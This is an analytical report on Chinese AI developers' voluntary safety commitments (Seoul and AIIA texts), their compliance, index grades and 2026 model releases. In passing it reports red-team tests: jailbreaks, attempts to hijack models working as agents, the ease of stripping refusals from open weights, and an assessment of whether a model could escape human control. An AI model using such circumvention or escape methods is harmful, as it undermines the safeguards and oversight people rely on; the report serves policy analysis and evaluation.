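# Whether to secure Chinese developers' signatures on frontier AI safety commitments

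## What have Chinese developers signed?

Chinese developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have signed two main sets of voluntary safety commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and three Chinese firms have since signed them. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms endorsed a domestic text, the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance (the AIIA commitments). People who work on AI governance disagree about whether getting more Chinese signatures on the Seoul commitments is worth the effort.

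A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept without adequate mitigation (the risk threshold), and what it does when a model nears that threshold. For instance, a developer might decide not to release a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon unless its safeguards reliably block that help. A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a system card is a report the developer publishes with one particular model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

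### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed at the summit. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists most of the best-known Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The only Chinese company listed is Zhipu AI, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, provided a statement that discussed aligning AI with human values but did not mention thresholds. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers approached other Chinese companies about signing before the summit, and that their absence did not necessarily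 mean they were uninterested.

The commitments are grouped under three "outcomes", of which the first matters most. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories will assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will set risk thresholds, explain how they chose them and give concrete examples of situations that would be intolerable. They will also describe the safeguards meant to keep risk below the thresholds, and the procedure they will follow if a model reaches one. Under that procedure, a developer proceeds only if it estimates that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough, the developer must not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

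This is a strong promise, but each developer decides most of its content. The text doesn't list the severe risks. A developer can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The main formal requirement is that someone should be able to tell whether a model has breached the threshold. Developers should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. Zhipu's home government is China's, because the text defines a home government by where a company has its headquarters.

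The second outcome is internal accountability. Signatories will assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first outcome. The third is transparency, which means reporting publicly on how they implement the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home government. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks.

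A preamble adds a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (testers trying to make a model misbehave), protecting unreleased model weights against theft, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do. The preamble also contains the only obligation with a deadline, which was for each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

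The commitments apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Under a literal reading, a company that trails the leaders could argue that none of its models is covered.

Two more Chinese firms joined just before the Paris deadline. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025 that the British government had added four companies to the list of signatories: the American firms Nvidia and Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax makes multimodal models and character chatbots. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. The summit opened three days later, and the commitments have no separate timetable for late signatories.

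That brought the total to 20, and it seems to have stayed there. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated on 7 February 2025, and a Chinese government think tank also counted 20 signatories in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of the American non-profit's November 2025 comparison of eight developers, lists Zhipu as a signatory and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as non-signatories. The claim that Zhipu is the only Chinese signatory still circulates. It was true when Singer made it on 28 January 2025 but has been false since 7 February 2025.

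### The AIIA commitments

The domestic commitments are more closely tied to the state than the phrase "industry pledge" suggests. The AIIA has 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from a European standards project in China. It works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), provides the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. CAICT also wrote the commitments, according to its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

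Singer thinks the ministry's implicit backing gives the promises particular weight, because industry initiatives in China usually track government priorities. He also notes that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and a joint self-discipline pledge, and these became a basis for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that pattern holds, a firm that signs an AIIA text may be seeing an early version of rules it will later have to obey. But one precedent is weak evidence, and the commitments have no binding enforcement.

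Seventeen firms endorsed the text on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Concordia AI is a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy that tracks Chinese safety policy and practice, and also advises on it. The six pledges, in the English version that AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) reproduces, come to this:

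1. Set up a safety team under a named leader, define "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risk through the whole life of a system, and take appropriate safety measures when open-sourcing.
2. Red-team models before releasing or updating them. For large models, test general reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
3. Protect training data against poisoning (the planting of corrupt data), and encrypt and control access to users' data and business secrets.
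4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, run regular penetration tests, and prepare a response to security incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about a model's capabilities, limitations and risks.
6. Advance frontier safety research, including research on bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in robots.

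The text has no deadline, but CAICT soon asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were implementing the pledges, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluation. Concordia AI says CAICT cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks in this request and encouraged firms to share their methods for evaluating risk.

CAICT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another ministry think tank released a revised text on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They did so in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), or China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, keeps the substance of the first five pledges. It adds a seventh, on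 international cooperation, which commits signatories to join global dialogues on AI safety, share experience in identifying and reducing risk, and help spread AI skills.

The sixth pledge changed more. Signatories now undertake to prevent safety risks in "frontier fields" and to assess how people might abuse AI systems in high-risk settings. However, Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the new wording no longer mentions agents or robots and does not define frontier risks. The pledge also drops the phrase about uncontrollable elements. It is therefore clearer about misuse by people but less thorough on systems that escape control. At the session where CAICT released it, Yu warned about misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the text mentions none of these.

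In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments on AI agents, led by the AIIA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports the signing but does not name the companies. These commitments are easy to confuse with a pact that 31 internet companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, signed a few months later. According to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026), a different body, the China Internet Association, released that pact, which covers how agents collect and use personal data.

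### How the two texts differ

The Seoul and AIIA commitments overlap a good deal. Both include red-teaming, public information about a model's capabilities and limits, and safety research. Singer concludes from close similarities in some of the wording that the Seoul text directly inspired the AIIA text. The table lists the points on which a signatory's obligations would differ.

| | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
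|---|---|---|
| Testing | Risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; internal and external red-teaming for severe threats | Red-teaming before each release or update; tests of reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance |
| Thresholds | Each developer sets its own, explains them and checks models against them | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
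| Duty to halt | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
| Transparency | A public safety framework and public reporting on implementation, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks; no framework |
| Open source | No specific clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Data security | Protection of unreleased model weights | Detailed pledges on training data, user data and infrastructure |
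| Deadline | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | None in the text; CAICT asked for reports by 15 March 2025 |
| Follow-up | No body with the job of checking | CAICT collects and publishes signatories' practices |

The main difference is in the second and third rows. The Seoul commitments centre on thresholds, and most of the first outcome is about setting, monitoring and acting on them. A firm that has signed only the AIIA text has promised to test its models but has not said what result would stop a release. The "baselines" in the first pledge could in principle serve as thresholds, but the text doesn't specify what a baseline should measure or what a firm must do when a model falls short of it.

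The AIIA text addresses open source more explicitly than the Seoul text, which has no clause on it. Publishing weights is presumably a way of deploying a model, however, in which case the Seoul text's general rule on thresholds would apply. The difference matters because many leading Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall. The AIIA text does not specify what counts as an appropriate measure. One candidate is staged release, in which a developer first offers a model through its own service and publishes the weights later, after further testing.

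Singer suggests that the Chinese drafters may have left thresholds out for economic reasons. The Chinese government wants AI to lift growth. It also wants to show that it will not overregulate, because it still worries about the effects of its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years. Red lines could therefore look too restrictive. Singer cites no drafter or official in support.

Singer's explanation is plausible, but Chinese AI policy is not opposed to red lines as such. On the same day as the revised commitments, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, presented a risk management framework for general-purpose AI developers, written with Concordia AI. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators short of them in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. An accompanying technical report tested 18 models against these red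 lines and indicators. CAICT has moved in this direction too, advising companies in its January 2026 report to decide how much frontier risk to accept and giving OpenAI's framework as an example. These facts better fit a narrower version of Singer's explanation, in which Chinese institutions will recommend thresholds in guidance but had not, by mid-2025, asked companies to commit to them. Even CAICT's 2026 report describes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release and leaves out the thresholds.

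Concordia AI's accounts of Chinese practice are among the most detailed in English, but it takes part in the field it describes, which gives it both inside knowledge and some stake in how well the field's efforts turn out. Besides co-writing the Shanghai framework, it runs its own platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models, as the archive of its *AI Safety in China* shows. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, contributed a supportive statement to the British press release on the Seoul commitments.

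### Which firms signed which text

All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments also signed the AIIA text. The larger companies signed only at home.

| Signed | Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| Both | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| AIIA only, since December 2024 | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, 360, SenseTime, Tencent, Volcano Engine (ByteDance) |
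| AIIA only, added by July 2025 | Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo, ZTE |
| Seoul only | None |
| Neither | Moonshot, StepFun |

ByteDance's cloud arm, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, is on the AIIA list, but ByteDance itself is not. The AIIA text does not specify whether a subsidiary's signature commits the ByteDance teams that train its models. Neither ByteDance nor any of its subsidiaries is on the Seoul list.

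Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is the clearest gap. It is not among the original seventeen AIIA signatories or the five more that Concordia AI found on the AIIA's website in July 2025, and CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. Moonshot could be one of the thirteen firms behind the agent-safety pledge. StepFun, a smaller developer, is also missing from both AIIA lists, although its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a July 2025 scientists' statement calling for global red lines on AI behaviour.

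AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), which Singer co-wrote, describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from a "second round" of commitments in July 2025, but it is unclear what this round was. CAICT's announcement of the revised text says research institutions released it and mentions no new signing by companies. CAICT's total of 22 matches the original 17 plus the five additions, which would leave DeepSeek on the list. The "second round" may refer to a disclosure exercise that month, in which 18 companies shared their safety practices with CAICT.

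## Have the signatories done what they promised?

On the public record, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have all broken the one Seoul promise that had a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework. The AIIA signatories have done better, partly because they promised less. Most have described their safety practices, but the pledges are so loose that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

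### The Seoul commitments

Zhipu is the easiest case, because the company itself reported that it had not yet published an official safety framework. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, the Future of Life Institute asked Seoul signatories to pick the highest description that fitted their framework, from unpublished to fully implemented, and Zhipu picked the lowest. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the Paris deadline.

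The previous edition of the index is inconsistent about whether Zhipu had published a framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. But the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the same edition, reports no public framework from Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The most likely explanation is that the first entry repeated Zhipu's own survey answer, since the entry's wording nearly matches one of the survey's options. If so, Zhipu never had a public framework, so it did not withdraw one between the two editions.

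Zhipu's other answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest that it has some of the staff and procedures a framework would describe. It reports a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It says it has tested rolling back a deployed model worldwide within twelve hours, ran a full emergency drill in the past year, and has round-the-clock contacts at government agencies for particular risks. It also reports a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which OpenAI said it did not have.

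These answers are encouraging if true, but the institute could not verify them. Zhipu has also not published the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what would trigger a notification. Asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable, Zhipu said it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and solutions remained uncertain. If the same reasoning explains the missing framework, it is a weak excuse, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced the same uncertainty and still published frameworks, which they later revised.

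The evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is thinner, because the index covers neither. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that tests frontier models, includes both, along with Zhipu, among the signatories without a framework. The list is undated and may be quite old, since METR's companion analysis, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had replaced by mid-2026. The latest dated finding is from October 2025, when Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the Paris summit, which was a fair excuse at the time but not for long afterwards. One of them may have published a framework since October 2025, though the first from a Chinese signatory would probably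 have attracted notice.

Zhipu and MiniMax have also discussed safety in their stock market listing documents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*, from February 2026, describes these disclosures as a new way to see how major Chinese developers talk about safety. They could be more informative than a voluntary pledge, since a company that misleads investors risks legal trouble. But a prospectus is not a safety framework, and Zhipu does not seem to treat its own as one. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. The Future of Life Institute sent out its survey more than three months later, and Zhipu answered that it had no published framework.

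### How the other Seoul signatories compare

Several non-Chinese signatories have missed the deadline too. Of the seventeen, METR lists twelve with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. France's Mistral, the American firm Inflection AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute have none. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Half of the six signatories with no framework or summary are therefore not Chinese. The Future of Life Institute confirms that Mistral still had no framework in June 2026 and gives it the lowest overall score of the nine developers it scored.

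Still, twelve out of seventeen is a much better record than none out of three. Three companies are too few to support a general claim about Chinese developers, but they are the only Chinese signatories.

Publishing a framework fulfils only the first part of the promise. METR says its list does not endorse the frameworks' contents, and some fall well short of the Seoul text. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach their red lines, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. That is hard to reconcile with the duty to halt in the Seoul text. The institute also finds that xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking a breach to a deployment decision. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally.

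So some of the best-known Western signatories would also fail a strict reading of the commitments. But outsiders can see where the Western companies fall short by comparing successive versions of a published document, which they cannot do for Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

### What the AIIA signatories have disclosed

Companies responded to CAICT's request for implementation details with disclosures in July 2025. CAICT reported in January 2026 that 18 companies had described their practices under the headings of the six pledges. There were 22 signatories, so about four seem to have disclosed nothing.

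CAICT's report also describes some Chinese companies' practices. China Mobile has issued an internal guide to the risks of AI infrastructure and services. Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety, and Alibaba's compliance requirements cover personal information, content safety, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life. These measures fit the first pledge reasonably well. On frontier risk, however, the report's example is OpenAI. CAICT had 18 sets of Chinese disclosures to draw on, so this may mean that none of them contained a good example.

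The format follows the pledges, so it leaves out risk thresholds and most of the other contents of a safety framework. Companies write the accounts themselves, and a signatory can report that it red-teams its models without publishing what the testers found.

There is outside evidence on some pledges. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams, which the first pledge requires. Alibaba splits the work between its Qwen team and its security team. The same pledge requires "realistic safety risk baselines". The institute found no published framework at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek that might contain them, but the pledge does not require publication, so a company with internal baselines would still meet this requirement.

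### The dispute over DeepSeek

The July disclosures bear on a disagreement about DeepSeek's absence from a "second round" of commitments that summer. Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported the absence in AI Frontiers and suggested that compliance would be a key indicator of how concerned Chinese developers are about safety. A reader replied beneath the article, calling it highly misleading. According to the reader, the "second round" was the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which no company had signed yet because it set out future tasks. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were implementing the original pledges.

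The reply is probably right on the main point, since CAICT's report gives a number of signatories only for the original commitments. "Work plan" is an odd name for a text that consists of pledges, but if no company signed it, we can learn nothing from DeepSeek's absence. It is harder to confirm that DeepSeek made a disclosure, because CAICT gives the total of 18 without names.

There are better reasons to doubt DeepSeek's commitment. It has not published a framework, did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and got the lowest grade of the three Chinese developers in the index.

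### CAICT's own tests

CAICT also tests models, and the results are less flattering than the companies' own accounts. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarises tests from July 2025 of nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. The tests examined how safe and secure the models were at coding. CAICT rated one of the 15 models as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

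All three companies had signed the AIIA commitments seven months earlier, but a poor result does not breach them, because the signatories promised to test their models but did not promise a particular score. It is also hard to hold any one company responsible because, as Ding points out, CAICT anonymises most of its results. At least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk, since eleven models were and Zhipu and DeepSeek had only six in the test between them. Zhipu's four models could have been the four safest, or all four could have been among the riskier eleven.

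Other findings that ChinAI translates have the same problem. CAICT reports that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful output at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to induce it, but does not name the model. An exception is DeepSeek's R1, which CAICT and Ant Group tested together. They found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. The Seoul commitments address considerably more severe risks.

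CAICT may have to keep results anonymous to get companies to take part. Ding says CAICT updates its tests regularly partly because it works with the AIIA, which brings in industry. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. This could make the tests much more useful for judging the pledges if CAICT names the models that do badly as well as those that earn certificates.

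### How often do Chinese developers publish safety reports?

The share of model releases that come with a safety report is a rough measure of how well developers are keeping the AIIA's transparency pledge. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese model releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, reports that only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

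In the same count, nine releases, or about 1%, had safety results at launch. This figure appears to be lower than the 3.6% because it leaves out safety reports that describe a developer's precautions without giving test results, and those published after the model came out. It is the better measure of whether users had test results when a model was released, while the 3.6% is the better guide to whether developers write about safety at all.

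Both figures probably make current practice at the leading companies look worse than it is. The count starts in 2021, almost four years before the AIIA commitments, and the 857 releases must include many models that were far from the frontier. Thorbecke gives no equivalent figure for Western developers. She also thinks practice is changing, and her examples include Tencent's system card for its Hy4 model and a third-party assessment, commissioned by DeepSeek, of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Even so, a rate this low is hard to reconcile with a pledge that most of China's leading developers have signed.

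### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most systematic comparison of individual companies is the Future of Life Institute's index. Its Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded the companies against an absolute standard, using public documents and survey answers. They weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains. The table gives the results for the three Chinese developers and, for comparison, Mistral and Anthropic, the lowest and highest scorers.

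| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (score out of 4.3) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | B |
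| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D- | B+ |

Zhipu and DeepSeek had both scored a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba's grade did not change. The Chinese companies do best on current harms, where benchmark results weigh heavily. They fail on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. That category is close to what the Seoul commitments are about. The institute recommends that all three publish a full framework. It also criticises them for leaving existential safety to government guidance, which it calls "complete passivity".

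The index gives companies credit for making promises, so it is an imperfect test of whether they keep them. Signing the Seoul commitments is one of its indicators. In the safety frameworks domain, companies without a framework could still gain a little for having signed relevant commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic". This helps explain why Zhipu and Alibaba scored above an F in that domain without having published a framework.

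The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer its survey, so Alibaba and DeepSeek may be doing more than their grades reflect. To reduce bias, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, which relies less on voluntary publication than the American system. DeepSeek's grade is the most dated of the three, because the institute assessed DeepSeek's V3.2 model and chose the companies before V4 came out.

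## Does signing change what a developer does?

Signing has probably done little to change how Chinese developers release models. Zhipu handled its August 2026 release more cautiously than its June one, but it had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier, so signing is unlikely to explain the change. Moonshot, which has signed neither text, reduced a model's hacking skills that autumn. These are only a few cases, though, and signing could have effects inside a company that outsiders never see.

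### How a signature could work

Signing could most directly change what a developer does by helping its own safety staff. If they want more time to test a model, they can remind managers that the company has publicly promised to assess its models before deployment. The Seoul text should help them more than the AIIA text, because its signatories agree to set thresholds and accept a duty to halt. But AIIA signatories agree to have a safety team under a named leader, which at least gives someone the job of arguing for more testing. There are no public accounts of such an argument at a Chinese developer, but companies rarely publicise their internal disputes.

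Outsiders can also cite the promise. The Future of Life Institute did so in its survey, and Zhipu responded with an admission but no framework. Journalists don't always cite the promise when they could. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* criticises Zhipu for publishing no safety framework with its GLM-5.2 model, but doesn't mention that Zhipu had promised one.

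Finally, regulators can use a pledge as a first draft of later rules. Singer treats the AIIA's self-discipline pledge of 2019–2020 as a forerunner of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He accepts that voluntary commitments don't replace regulation, and sees them as a temporary measure until governments establish something permanent.

The precedent supports signing the AIIA text more strongly than signing the Seoul text, because CAICT officials drafted both AIIA pledges. Seoul's ideas could still reach Chinese law indirectly if the AIIA text borrowed from them, as Singer believes, but the AIIA text leaves out the thresholds. It is also unclear how much the signatures mattered in 2019–2020, since regulators might have built on CAICT's recommendations however many companies had endorsed them. If so, the drafting influenced regulation more than the signatures did, and one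 more signature would add little.

### Why it might change nothing

The sceptical case is that a developer faces few consequences for breaking its promise. Nobody enforces the Seoul commitments, and Zhipu remained on the British government's list of signatories after missing the deadline for a safety framework. Investors don't seem to have minded. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion at its January 2026 listing to about $65 billion in mid-July.

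Companies may also sign commitments to do what they already do. A developer that already has a safety team and a testing routine gives up little by promising to have them, while one that lacks them may prefer not to sign. Signatories would then behave better on average than non-signatories even if signing had no effect.

A signatory's good safety record isn't enough to show that signing worked. Better evidence would be a change in conduct soon after signing, a difference between signatories and otherwise similar non-signatories, or a company citing its commitment as the reason for a decision against its commercial interests. Zhipu is the best test case because it has signed both texts and outsiders have examined its recent models closely.

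### Zhipu's June release

Zhipu offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later under the permissive MIT licence (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and roughly level with an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

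CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers added publicly available jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws, without the malicious framing. It complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI also used publicly known attacks to try to hijack the model while it worked as an agent, and it resisted all of them.

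SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, got a worse result. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. The two evaluations' cyber results are consistent if SaferAI's tasks had no stated malicious purpose, since that would make them closer to CAISI's longer tasks, which GLM-5.2 also accepted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards largely did not impede its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

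CAISI tested the American models with their service-level protections switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu might apply to its hosted service. The comparison fairly reflects what each developer lets people use, since anyone can run GLM-5.2 as CAISI did, but it is a poor guide to the two countries' online services. CAISI also notes that people with the weights can remove a model's refusals entirely.

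Two years after signing the Seoul commitments, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, without showing the public how it had assessed the risks. It published no results of its own on safeguards, cyber capabilities or resistance to hijacking, though it may have tested these privately. The AIIA pledge on transparency would still apply even if Zhipu argued that GLM-5.2 was not a frontier model because it trailed the American leaders.

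One finding gives some support to the idea that signing matters. GLM-5.2, whose developer signed the Seoul commitments, did better on several of CAISI's safeguard tests than the other Chinese models, including those from DeepSeek, which has not signed. But the comparison covers very few companies, and their models also differ in age and training.

### Zhipu's August release

Zhipu was more careful two months later, when it launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios, in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, reports that Zhipu gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5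 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 was a real change, but a smaller one than it sounds, because the company had already put GLM-5.2 on its own service before publishing the weights. The new elements were a longer gap between the two steps, outside testers and a stated safety reason. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists GLM-5.3 as available to Zhipu's paying customers while the weights were on hold. In the same period, Zhipu published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

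At launch, Zhipu released its own cyber benchmark scores, which showed GLM-5.3 level with the best American models at finding known flaws but well behind them at turning flaws into working attacks. It also opened a website listing vulnerabilities that its models had found. But Zhipu's model card for the published weights, *GLM-5.3*, reports capability scores and no safety results, and does not describe what the security partners tested or found.

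It is therefore hard to tell what changed before the weights came out. According to ChinaTechNews, Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect Zhipu's own service, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training comes with the weights, but AISI warns that users can often reverse it easily. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. The two weeks may have helped defenders find and fix some flaws first, even if the model stayed the same.

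Zhipu does not appear to have cited the Seoul commitments. The model card doesn't mention them, and neither do the company statements that Axios and ChinaTechNews report. The Seoul text describes release as depending on a threshold, but Zhipu announced the length of the delay in advance and named no result that would have extended it.

Zhipu also says in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Zhipu had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so it must have expected some improvement. But according to DeepLearning.AI, the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities grew more than the company intended. A safety framework with checks during training might have caught this earlier.

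### What other developers did that autumn

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but does not stand out from developers that had not, as it should if signing made the difference. Tencent, which has signed only the AIIA text, launched its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026 and said it planned to publish the weights and system card in the following days (Tencent, 2026). The card ran to 81 pages, and Thorbecke says it made Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks. The card comes much closer to meeting the Seoul commitments than anything Zhipu published with GLM-5.3.

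*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4. The company describes the data it did use as defensive security data. For an open-weight model, limiting the data is probably a more durable precaution than refusal training, because teaching a model missing skills is harder than removing its refusals.

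Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to Thorbecke, and Concordia AI covered the change in late October. Moonshot has signed neither text, so this is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that signatures matter.

DeepSeek's outside assessment of V4 Pro went beyond its AIIA pledges, which include loss of control only as a research topic. But unless the assessment was of a later version, it probably came too late to affect the release of the weights, because AISI had already tested V4 Pro as an open-weight model in the summer.

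Thorbecke also credits Alibaba with adding guardrails to its latest flagship model and notes that the company kept a more powerful version closed. ByteDance set up a safety department, which Concordia AI covered in October. MiniMax and 01.AI, the other two Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, are not among Thorbecke's examples.

| Developer | Seoul | AIIA | Conduct in 2026 | Main weakness |
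|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | Released GLM-5.2 weights after three days; held GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks of testing | No framework, threshold or safeguard results |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | Not among Thorbecke's examples | No known framework |
| 01.AI | Yes | Yes | Not among Thorbecke's examples | No known framework |
| Tencent | No | Yes | 81-page system card with third-party tests; limited cyber training data | Covers one model |
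| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Outside assessment of V4 Pro for loss of control | May have come after the weights |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | New guardrails; kept its strongest model closed | Possible commercial motive |
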